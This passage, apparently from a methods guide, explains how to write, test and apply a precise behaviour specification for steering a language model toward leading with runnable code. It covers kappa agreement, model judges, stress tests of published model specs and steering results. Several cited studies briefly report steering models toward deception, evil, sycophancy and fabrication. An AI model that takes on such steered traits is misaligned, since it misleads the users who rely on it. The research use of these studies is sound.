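| Code alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
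| Code, then 40 words | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Code, then 300 words | no | no | yes | no |
| 40 words, then code | no | yes | no | no |

The three readings agree only on an answer that is nothing but code. If one person wrote the pairs with "no prose" in mind and another judged the results by "code first", the team could report a success without having agreed on what it wanted. The final text combines "code first" with a limit on prose rather than a ban, because some of the wanted answers used a sentence or two to name a library or mention an exception.

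An answer has to meet every condition to count. If each condition earned separate points, a model could get most of the marks for short answers that begin with broken code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same rule for programming tasks in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, where a model passed a task only if its code passed every correctness test and followed every style instruction that applied.

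### Rulings on hard cases

Some answers will be borderline however carefully the specification is worded. *The Importance of Professional Discourse for the Continual Advancement of Practice Standards*, a paper on training behaviour technicians, suggests listing examples and non-examples to clarify a skill without defining it too rigidly. The rulings in a specification serve the same purpose, and four cases from the coding example show how a team might make them.

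A user pastes in a program and asks, "Why does this deadlock?" (A program deadlocks when two parts of it wait for each other and neither can continue.) The team rules this question out of scope, even though the prompt contains code and a corrected program might be useful. The user asked for a cause, and an answer with at most 60 words of prose may not have room to explain it. "How do I fix this deadlock?" is in scope, but a prompt that asks both questions is not, because the user has explicitly asked for an explanation.

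Another user asks how to merge two files and adds, "No code, please, just describe the idea." This prompt is also out of scope, but the software still adds the vector at every token unless the team builds something to detect such prompts. Developers commonly train models to settle conflicts between instructions by rank, so that a company's standing instructions override a user's request, but a steering vector isn't an instruction and has no rank. The team also can't rely on the model to follow the user's request despite the vector. On the benchmark in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, where prompts contained conflicting instructions of up to 12 different ranks, even the best models passed only about 40% of the tasks. Those tasks are harder than following one plain request, but the results show that models don't always resolve conflicts correctly. The team therefore counts code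 in the answer as an unwanted side effect and includes prompts like this one in the final test.

A third answer contains good code that fails on the judge's computer because it uses a library that isn't installed there or needs a key (a secret string that identifies a customer to an online service). If "runs as written" meant running on any computer, almost no answers to questions about online services would pass. The team therefore allows a library that the user must install, as long as the answer names it, and a marked placeholder for a key, password or address that only the user has. The answer must supply sample values for everything else, so `items` in the example above still fails.

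The last case is an answer with working code, 45 words of prose and a 30-word warning that the code leaves a database open to attack. With the warning, the answer has 75 words of prose, which is over the limit. Counting the warning would reward the model for leaving warnings out, which conflicts with the word "safely" in the purpose sentence. Exempting everything that looks like a warning would let the model fill a page with advice about backups and testing. The team therefore exempts a warning only if it names a specific harm that the code could cause.

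### The final text

The limits of 60 and 10 words are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

> Purpose: A programmer can copy the code, run it safely and get the result without reading an explanation first.
>
> 1. Scope: The user asks how to do something in code, or asks for code that does it. Database queries and shell commands count as code. A prompt is out of scope if it asks why something happens, asks for an explanation or asks for an answer without code.
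>
> 2. Observable act: The answer first gives code that does what the user asked.
>
> 3. Threshold: The code parses, runs as written and produces the result the user asked for. The answer has at most 60 words of prose outside the code, of which at most 10 come before it. An answer must meet all these conditions to show the behaviour.
>
> 4. Counterpart behaviour: The answer first explains correctly, in prose, how to do the task. Any code comes later.
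>
> 5. What must stay the same: the answer's accuracy, tone, programming language and warnings about specific harms; the requests the model refuses; and the answers to out-of-scope prompts.
>
> 6. Rulings:
>
> - "Why does this deadlock?" is out of scope. "How do I fix this deadlock?" is in scope. A prompt that asks both is out of scope.
> - If the user asks for an answer without code, any code in the answer is an unwanted side effect.
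> - The code may need a library that the user has to install, if the answer names it. A marked placeholder may stand for a key, password or address that only the user has. The answer must supply sample values for everything else.
> - A warning does not count towards the 60 words if it names a specific harm that this code could cause. General advice does count.
> - Comments above the first working line of code count as prose before the code. Other comments do not count as prose.

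This specification is much longer than the phrase "gives working examples rather than explanations", mostly because of the scope and the rulings. A simpler target, such as answering entirely in capital letters, would need fewer rulings, but the team would still have to decide what to do about code and web addresses that stop working in capitals.

### When to stop revising

The team wrote most of this text after reading answers, and there is good evidence that people need to work in that order. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers evaluate a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The developers used a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks and compared the checks with their own grades. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output,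 and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two developers had required that the extracted entities be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing how common exceptions were, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover and refine their criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. Those who had chosen criteria before grading anything regretted it, and one said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

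Reading outputs also showed that the developers used the same wording to mean different things. They all had a criterion against hashtags in the extracted names, but given a tweet with "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched what only one of them wanted. A ruling with "#Nike" as its example would have revealed the disagreement immediately.

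Not every revision may be an improvement. The experts in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* also added criteria after seeing the model's answers. Some of these filled real gaps. For example, a dietitian named two more diets to exclude because an answer had recommended unsuitable ones. Others repeated features of the answers the experts had just seen. The experts had written no criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but afterwards they averaged 1.4 such criteria in nutrition and 1.8 in maths, including a request for bulleted lists. The researchers ask whether this is real drift or a kind of overfitting, in which people fit their standards to the particular outputs they saw. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and review the outputs later, although they did not test whether this leads to more reliable scores.

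A team can follow both studies, even though their advice seems opposite, by writing the purpose first and the details afterwards. Someone who has just read several neatly formatted answers may want to add bulleted lists to the coding specification, but the purpose sentence, written before any of those answers, gives no reason to include them.

The thirty answers come from the unsteered model, and a steered model may fail in ways that none of them show. It might print the same snippet three times, or give correct code in the wrong programming language. The team should therefore expect to revise the specification again after reading the first answers from a rough trial vector. Once that is done and two readers have tested the wording, the team can freeze the specification and build the full set of contrast pairs.

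Freezing the text means keeping its exact words. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that searches for a good set of judging criteria, then fixes the wording before applying it to new cases. A deterministic judging model then gives the same record the same verdict every time. If the wording changed, the team could not tell whether a higher score came from a better vector or a more generous standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) raises this problem for criteria that change during training, when a higher score may reflect the new criteria rather than a better model.

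Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, even with much more time, and compare them to the law, where courts keep refining their standards as new cases arise. If they are right, the frozen text will be wrong about some case. When the team finds one, it can judge the case by the existing wording, record it and save the change for the next version. It then has to judge the old answers again under the new version before comparing any scores. An unrecorded change is worst after the team has seen the results on the held-out set, because it will be tempted to redefine the behaviour to fit whatever its vector does successfully.

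People can apply the same specification differently over time. In the study of mothers and babies, observers regularly coded recordings that experienced coders had also coded, and had to retrain if their accuracy slipped. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar check on people who rated research ideas in two waves. A control idea appeared in both waves, so a change in its rating showed how far the raters' standards had shifted. The team can do this with little extra work by mixing ten of its original thirty answers, unlabelled, into the final batch. If the verdicts on those ten have changed, the judges' standards have changed too, and it isn't safe to compare the final scores with earlier ones.

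### Whether precision replaces the aim with a proxy

A serious objection to all this precision is that a model could satisfy the team's rule about 60 words without saving programmers any time, which was the team's goal. The team might not notice because it is looking only at the score.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a theoretical result that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true goal that has no correlation with the list. This result is limited, because that goal need not resemble anything the team cares about. A more worrying practical problem is that a model trained on fixed criteria learns to satisfy them all, after which the score no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

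A steering vector made by averaging differences is less subject to this pressure, because the calculation of v doesn't use the judge's score. But the team still chooses the layer, the steering strength and perhaps the pairs by trying several and keeping those that score best. If the team tries 200 combinations, it may well select one that scores well only because of a gap in the specification's wording.

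The ruling on comments closes such a gap. Comments are notes inside code that the computer ignores. A model could open with a 200-word explanation written as comments, followed by three lines of code, and have no prose outside the code. An earlier version of the text would have allowed this answer, although the programmer would have to scroll past the whole explanation. Allowing a lead-in of up to 10 words corrects the opposite mistake. A strict reading of "first gives code" would exclude an answer that begins "You can use slicing:", even though those four words don't inconvenience the programmer.

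The team found both errors by using the purpose sentence. For each ruling, the team imagines an answer that passes and asks whether it would still annoy the programmer in the purpose sentence. It then imagines an answer that fails and asks whether it would have satisfied that programmer. If either answer is yes, the ruling probably needs to change. The team does this before the freeze. Judges do not use the purpose sentence to overrule the six parts, because each judge would then go back to relying on a personal idea of what saves time.

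*Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines scoring criteria automatically, has a similar check for criteria that a weak, evasive answer could pass and a strong one might fail. It checks prohibitions especially closely, because an answer with no content satisfies them automatically. "At most 60 words of prose" is one such prohibition, and it is safe here only because the same answer must also contain code that does what the user asked. Rubricon also looks for criteria that reward an answer for announcing a method without carrying it out correctly. In the coding example, an answer gets no credit for describing its code as tested.

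Behaviour analysts can define a response by its form or by its effect on the environment, and they usually give more weight to the effect, according to Penn State World Campus. "Opens with code" and "at most 60 words" describe form, while "produces the result that the user asked for" describes an effect. A model can imitate the form of a good answer to any question without solving the task, but it can't produce the right result that way. A specification that described only form would therefore be much easier to pass without serving its purpose.

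In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, broad principles caught some harms that detailed ones missed, which is another reason to keep a broad sentence next to the precise text. The experiments don't show that a purpose sentence works in steering. This one is also vague, since two people could disagree about what "safely" covers. The vagueness matters less here than it would in the threshold, because the team consults the sentence a few times while drafting, while the judges apply the threshold to every answer.

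The team can also estimate how far the specification has moved from what they wanted. They mark ten or twenty new answers by instinct, as they did at the start, and then judge the same answers by the specification. The answers need to be new because the team fitted the wording to the original thirty. Suppose the verdicts agree on 18 of 20 answers (again, illustrative figures). The two disagreements are over correct code that uses an outdated function and a good answer with 63 words of prose. The team might add a ruling about outdated functions. They should probably leave the limit at 60 words, since any other limit would also reject some good answers that ran slightly over.

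The people who wrote the specification can't test whether it is clear to others, because they remember what they meant. The standard in behaviour analysis is that someone unfamiliar with the case can apply the definition, so the specification now has to go to readers who had no part in writing it.

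## Testing whether two readers apply the specification alike

Two people who had no part in writing the specification label the same 100 answers separately, using only its text. They write "yes" if an answer shows the behaviour and "no" if it doesn't. Any answer to an out-of-scope prompt gets a "no".

The 100 answers should include borderline ones, because almost any two people will agree about a working snippet with no prose or an essay with no code, whatever the specification says. The team adds answers with 55 or 65 words of prose, answers whose code needs a library, and answers to prompts that ask both how and why. The readers also need a computer to run the code, because nobody can reliably tell whether code works by reading it.

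### Calculating kappa

The simplest measure is the share of answers to which both readers gave the same label. But two people who tossed coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would match if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall share of yes labels. If one reader labels a share p of the answers yes and the other a share q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

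Suppose the two readers apply the third draft, "gives working examples rather than explanations", to 100 answers (all counts for the coding example are illustrative). Both say yes to 40 answers and no to 20. They disagree on the other 40, and each says yes to half of those. Each reader therefore says yes 60 times, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Observed agreement is 0.60, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17, which means the readers agreed only slightly more often than if they had ignored the answers and said yes at the same rate.

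With the final text, they disagree on 10 answers, again split evenly.

| Text | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Observed | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third draft | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Final text | 46 | 44 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Kappa is uncertain with only 100 answers. A rough 95% interval is −0.03 to 0.37 for the draft and 0.68 to 0.92 for the final text. That is precise enough to show that agreement is higher for the final text, but not to distinguish a kappa of 0.80 from one of 0.75.

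There is no natural threshold for sufficient agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user disputes what they said, reports an overall kappa of 0.58 between two expert readers. For whether the chatbot explicitly apologised, kappa was 0.91. Readers can point to an apology, whereas most of the study's other categories required finer distinctions. The agreement a team needs also depends on the size of the effect it expects. Ten disagreements in 100 matter little if steering raises the number of successes from 30 to 80, but they could obscure a rise from 30 to 35.

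### When one label is rare

Now suppose the readers disagree on 10 answers, just as they did with the final text, but both say yes to only 2 and no to 88. Chance agreement rises to 0.87 and kappa falls to 0.23. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this as a paradox of kappa, which appears when most cases fall into one category or when a reader strongly favours one label.

The low value is still informative. Of the 12 answers that at least one reader marked yes, both readers marked only 2 yes, so there is little evidence that they agree on what deserves a yes. Raw agreement does not show this. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a judge that says no to everything. If 10 of 100 answers deserve a yes, this judge is right 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

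Some researchers drop kappa when labels are very uneven. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two adjusted measures instead. One of these, PABAK, assumes chance agreement on a yes/no question is always one half. It would give 0.80 to both of our sets with 10 disagreements, but it would also give 0.80 to the judge that always says no. It is safer to report kappa and raw agreement together, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

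The team can avoid most of the problem by choosing the answers so that about half of them seem to show the behaviour.

### Sorting the disagreements

Kappa shows how much the readers disagree but not why. To find out, the team asks both readers to point to the words in the specification that decided each disputed label. With the third draft, the 40 disagreements might sort like this:

| Cause | Number | Example | Repair |
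|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | 15 | The user asks how a list differs from a tuple (two ways of storing items in Python), and the answer shows working code for each. The readers disagree about whether this is a request for code. | Rewrite the scope or add a ruling |
| Unclear threshold | 21 | Working code comes first, followed by 150 words of explanation. The readers disagree about whether that is too much. | Add or change a limit in the threshold |
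| Plain error | 4 | The code sorts a list instead of reversing it, and one reader didn't notice. | Leave the wording alone and have readers run the code |

The team should call a disagreement a reader's error only if the reader withdraws the label after rereading the specification. Otherwise, a team that is fond of its wording will be tempted to blame the reader every time. The team should calculate kappa before anyone corrects a label. It also helps to let readers mark answers for which either label would be defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that criteria often allow several reasonable readings, which a forced choice between labels conceals. Two readers might both hesitate and then write "yes", and the team would never learn that the specification was unclear.

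Wording can cause even plain errors. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a medical criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small judging model, correctly explained that an answer broke this rule and then recorded the criterion as met. Another model made the same mistake without giving an explanation. People also make mistakes with negatives, so "yes" should mean that the condition is met for every question on the readers' form. "Are there at most 60 words of prose?" is better than "Is the prose too long?"

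After revising the text, the team needs new answers and preferably new readers. The old readers have heard the team explain what it meant and would probably agree with each other more even if the new wording were no clearer.

### Bringing in a model judge

The final test may involve thousands of answers, so most teams use a model as the judge. The model gets the same text as the human readers and labels the same 100 answers. The team then calculates the kappa between the model and each reader and compares it with the kappa between the readers. If the readers agree reasonably well with each other, a model that agrees with them about as well may be good enough.

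In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, an expert labelled 320 answers using the same instructions as the judging model. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the other labels. Kappa for what became of the disputed claim was 0.52 between the model and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The researchers concluded that much of the difficulty lay in the category itself. Replacing the judge with a better model would probably not have helped much.

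The team should check each condition separately, because a good overall figure can hide a bad clause. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine one criterion that most answers meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and another that few answers meet, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the verdicts could give a kappa of about 0.85. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found this problem in practice when it compared three judging models with a human consensus on seven criteria for answering users with psychosis. The models' overall kappas were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

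A team with three or more human readers can also use the method in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one person at a time and tests whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied this method with three graduate students and 50 items per task. One judging model succeeded against two of the three students and another against all three.

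Once the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the final score. Suppose the judge says yes to 95% of the answers that people accept and to 10% of those they reject. If it says yes to 40% of the steered answers, the estimated true share is

(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.35

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a correction of this kind, with a confidence interval that also accounts for the limited number of human-labelled answers. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the final test answers as on the labelled ones. Steering could change that rate, for instance by producing repetitive code that the judge mistakes for a complete program, so people should check some steered answers too. Fan and colleagues, for example, had people check their judge's verdicts.

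### One overall score or a list of criteria

The team can ask a model judge for a single verdict or ask about each condition in turn. The evidence is mixed on which approach is more consistent, and most of it concerns summaries, conversations and essays.

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) broke qualities such as fluency into yes/no questions ("Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?") and used the share of yes answers as the score. Across 12 judging models, average agreement between models was 0.45 higher than with overall scores from 1 to 5. Agreement with people improved less evenly. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

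*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research questions, reports a similar gain. Replacing scores on abstract qualities with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between judging models from 0.35 to 0.82, though the researchers had not yet compared the judges with human experts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) kept the criteria the same and changed only the available verdicts. Models matched people about 20 percentage points better when the choice was yes or no than when partial credit was also allowed. Part of that gap is expected, because matching is easier with two options than with three.

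More recent judges start from a higher level of agreement. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on SummEval. Average agreement was 0.84 with a single prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1 that does not correct for chance. It rose to 0.96 when a small program scored the models' answers to a checklist. Some of this gain may come from the program, which was trained to map every model's answers to the same human ratings. Without the program, the share of yes answers predicted human ratings of coherence less well than the single prompt did.

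Han and Kim separated the effect of listing criteria from the effect of rewriting them. Five models judged three sets of answers, and the researchers measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two judges. Listing the original instructions without rewriting them lowered alpha slightly on two sets, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations, and barely changed it on the third.

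They then had a model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, alpha rose to 0.646, while rewriting the same number of other clauses left it at 0.572. But the judges agreed no more closely with the human experts. Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model may have settled each ambiguity in a way the experts did not intend. On the other two sets, the rewriting had no clear effect even on agreement between judges.

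Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that representative examples and added context tended to increase agreement between models and human raters, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it. The effect depended on the model. On one essay task, these additions improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria but reduced a Llama model's agreement on three. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always help.

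For the coding example, asking about each condition separately makes sense, mainly because it shows which one caused a failure. A program can count the words and run the code, leaving the judge to decide whether the result is what the user asked for. Since an answer must meet every condition, small disagreements add up. If two judges disagree about 3% of answers on each of five conditions, they could disagree on up to 15% of the final verdicts.

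### Stress tests of published specifications

AI developers also write specifications for their models' general behaviour. To find where these fail, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 prompts that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from four companies answered them. A judging model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers measured divergence by the spread of the scores. More than 70,000 prompts produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

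To connect this with the specification's wording, the researchers tested five OpenAI models against the specification OpenAI publishes for them. Three judging models read the whole document and decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five models failed to get a clear pass on 1.1% of a random sample of prompts, and on 5.1% of prompts where their answers diverged strongly. The researchers reason that if five different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could satisfy the text. In one case, a principle about assuming good intentions favoured answering, while a safety principle favoured refusing.

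Divergence alone doesn't show that the wording is at fault. Models from other companies were not trained on OpenAI's document, and even OpenAI's models may differ because training worked better on some than on others. The researchers also chose prompts meant to be difficult, and such prompts can cause both divergence and failure even when the text is clear.

Disagreement between judges is more direct evidence, because they all read the same document and the same answer. Across 5,000 answers, the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more judges) of 0.42. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories was inaccurate. The researchers read such cases and attributed most to different interpretations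 of the text, not oversight. Our team sorts disagreements between its human readers in the same way.

Agreement between models doesn't show that the wording is sound either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although, on the researchers' reading, the specification required them to present such views. In another case, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defence, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges passed all these answers. Whether this difference is a gap in the specification depends on whether OpenAI meant to leave the choice open, as the coding specification deliberately does with code comments.

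The team can run a small version of this test before finalizing the text. It asks a model for a few hundred prompts near the edge of the scope, has three other models judge the answers, and reads the cases where the judges disagree. As Han and Kim's results suggest, people who know what the specification is for should then settle each ambiguity.

### Why agreement is not enough

The team could get an excellent kappa by replacing its whole specification with "contains a code block". If both readers said yes to 49 answers and no to 50, and disagreed on one, kappa would be 0.98. But as with the second draft, code that crashes and a long essay with a snippet at the end would both meet this specification, and the programmer in the purpose sentence wants neither.

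Readers can also agree because they share a habit that the users lack. Two experienced programmers might both accept `print(items[::-1])` because they assume `items` is defined, while a user who copies the line gets an error. The team can catch some of these mistakes by giving a few answers that both readers accepted to a programmer who needs to do the task, and watching whether the programmer gets the result without asking for help.

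## Which precisely specified behaviours a vector can produce

A behaviour that is easy to check may still be hard to produce with a vector. For example, any two readers will agree on whether an answer contains exactly three bullet points, but a vector might not be able to make a model write three. The team therefore looks at what others have managed to steer before it writes hundreds of contrast pairs.

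### Success rates for 150 concepts

Fan and colleagues steered models with 1.7, 2 and 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. Their dataset, ASTEER, contains about 1.42 million answers. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Three people checked a random sample of 600 answers, and Cohen's kappa between their labels and GPT-5-nano's was 0.83.

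The concepts fall into three groups of 50. Surface features include capital letters, emojis and a fixed number of bullet points. Mid-level behaviours include a formal tone, step-by-step instructions and asking a clarifying question. The last group covers personas, topics and the overall framing of the answer. With difference-of-means vectors, the success rates were:

| Model | Surface features | Mid-level behaviours | Personas, topics and framing |
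|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |

Surface features are the easiest to check, but they had the lowest success rate on every model. The ranking by success rate was the same for vectors from a classifier.

These rates probably understate what a tuned vector can do, because they look like averages over every strength tested, including those that were far too weak or too strong. Fan and colleagues don't say how they combined the strengths, but they tried 45 for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for classifier vectors. Multiplying 3 models by 150 concepts, 50 prompts and all 63 strengths gives 1,417,500, which matches the size of the dataset.

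On that reading, a vector that works on every prompt at 9 of the 45 strengths and fails at the rest would score 20%, and so would one that works on a fifth of the prompts at every strength. Tuning the strength would make the first very useful but would not improve the second. The averages are therefore better evidence of which kinds of behaviour are easier to steer than of how often a tuned vector would succeed.

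Even that comparison is rough. Surface features may score low partly because steering them works only in a narrow range of strengths. The study also deliberately included some concepts that seemed impossible to steer, such as exactly three bullet points, to cover failures as well as successes.

The mid-level group, which did best, includes the two concepts closest to the coding example (a minimal working example, and example-first then explanation) as well as the reverse, explanation-first then example. But the paper gives no separate results for any of the three, and none of the 50 prompts asks for code, so even a high success rate would be weak evidence about programming questions.

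### Traits, personas and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at a single layer. For comparison, they gave the same model a prompt that began "You are" and described the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour:

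| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. The model evidently has that knowledge, since a prompt brings it out, but adding a vector doesn't.

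Their results for format were mixed. Steering produced double spacing, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. It is also unclear how format compares with personality. When the researchers varied the steering strength, format cues and archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits, which is hard to reconcile with the averages above. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

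Both studies found that vectors control surface format, such as bullet points, unreliably. Their results on personas can both be true, because they made different comparisons. In ASTEER, persona vectors did almost as well as vectors for mid-level behaviours, but ASTEER did not compare vectors with prompting. In Bas and Novak's study, persona vectors did far worse than prompting. A persona vector could succeed more often than a vector for bullet points and still do much worse than a prompt.

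The gap between 90.8 for personality traits and success rates below 30% in ASTEER is also misleading, because Bas and Novak scored coherence and relevance separately from the behaviour. Across all their behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. An exuberant answer that ignores the question could score highly for extraversion in their evaluation but would count as over-steered in ASTEER.

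Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, made the comparison fairer by adjusting the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. They then measured how strongly each set of answers showed three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. On Llama 3.1 8B, trait scores averaged 30.2 with a difference-of-means vector and 95.7 with prompting. The near tie that Bas and Novak found for misaligned behaviours therefore probably depends on accepting less coherent answers.

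All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the prompts are general questions, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to programming. A poor result can also be due to the vector rather than the behaviour. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the method of adding the vector the same and varied only the activations it came from. This substantially changed the success rate across three models and four kinds of task.

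### Languages, libraries, formats and lengths

The closest evidence for the coding example comes from Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters between Python and C++, and between the libraries in each of four pairs, such as Matplotlib and Seaborn, which both draw charts. They computed each vector from prompts that called for one option and prompts that called for the other. They chose the layer using half of a set of neutral prompts, which named neither option, and tested the vector on the other half.

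Without steering, the models mostly defaulted to common options such as Python and rarely wrote C++. The vectors shifted all three models towards the target and often almost completely determined CodeGemma-7B's choice. Common languages and libraries were generally easier to induce than rare ones.

Checking which library a program uses is as easy as counting bullet points, so being easy to check doesn't make a behaviour hard to steer. Whether the model already tends to produce both alternatives probably matters more. Answers to programming questions commonly open with either code or an explanation, which is encouraging for the coding example.

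However, the judge in this study checked only whether an answer used the target language or library, not whether the code worked. When the researchers increased the strength for one of the pairs, the output became repetitive or incomplete. A vector for the coding example could likewise make more answers open with code but cause less of that code to run.

The vectors also often overrode explicit requests. Models asked for one library wrote code with the other, and a vector towards code could make a model write code even when the user had asked for an answer without it.

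In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) studied format and length. They contrasted requests that included an instruction, such as "Format the output as JSON" (a standard text format for data), with the same requests without it. They then steered four models of up to 9 billion parameters without giving them the written instruction.

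The share of answers in the right format rose from about 10% to about 30%. On one model, steering worked well for writing entirely in lower case. It worked poorly for ending with a required sentence, because that sentence differed from prompt to prompt and an average over many such prompts is unlikely to contain the one required in a given case.

To control length, the researchers built a single vector for brevity. As they raised its strength from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 40, the model's description of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23. When a prompt set a limit of between one and five sentences, the vector made the model more likely to keep to it.

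A brevity vector gives a team control over length, but no steering strength corresponds to a fixed length such as 60 words, because the same strength produces answers of different lengths to different questions. Stolfo and colleagues also report positive results for exact lengths, so a team that needed one could try, but their main results are for shortening answers by degree.

### Why exact rules are harder

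One reason format is difficult may be that ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. When Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations, they found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. To write exactly three bullet points, a model has to start a new point three times and then stop, so a constant push towards bullet points is likely to produce too few or too many.

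The researchers tested this idea with the format instructions that Stolfo and colleagues had used. When they trained a vector for one layer and added it equally at every token, 11% to 19% of answers had the right format, depending on the model. When they also trained the method to vary the vector's strength from token to token, 55% to 66% did. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from adding a constant vector, not from the model being unable to represent the format.

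Negative instructions can cause a different problem. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions not to use a particular word, but adding it made the word more likely. They had to build a vector for including the word and subtract it instead. The coding team will compare answers rather than instructions, so it may not have this problem, but "start with code" is still a safer target than "avoid explanations".

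### Choosing what the vector should do

The team decides to steer towards a tendency: lead with runnable code. It doesn't expect the vector to enforce the limit of 60 words. The specification doesn't change. The team only decides which of its conditions the vector should help with:

| Condition | Role of the vector | What else the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Code comes first | Make this more likely | Count how often it happens |
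| At most 60 words of prose | Perhaps shorten the answer | State the limit in a prompt and count the words |
| The code runs and does what the user asked | Avoid making this worse | Use only working code in the positive texts and run the model's code |

The vector probably can't do much about the last condition, because making a model start with code doesn't give it an ability to solve the task that it lacks.

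The team could add a second vector for brevity. Stolfo and colleagues steered for format and length at once by adding a vector for each at different layers, and both improved. But the team would then have two strengths to tune, and a sentence in the prompt asking for brevity would be much easier to change.

This division also helps the team interpret failures. Suppose the vector raises the number of answers that open with working code from 30 to 75 in 100, but 40 of those contain more than 60 words of prose. Only 35 answers meet the full specification. The vector has still had its intended effect, so the team should try to shorten the prose before rebuilding the vector.

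### Whether an instruction works better

The team could tell the model, "Give working code first, then at most 60 words of prose." Published comparisons suggest trying this before building a vector.

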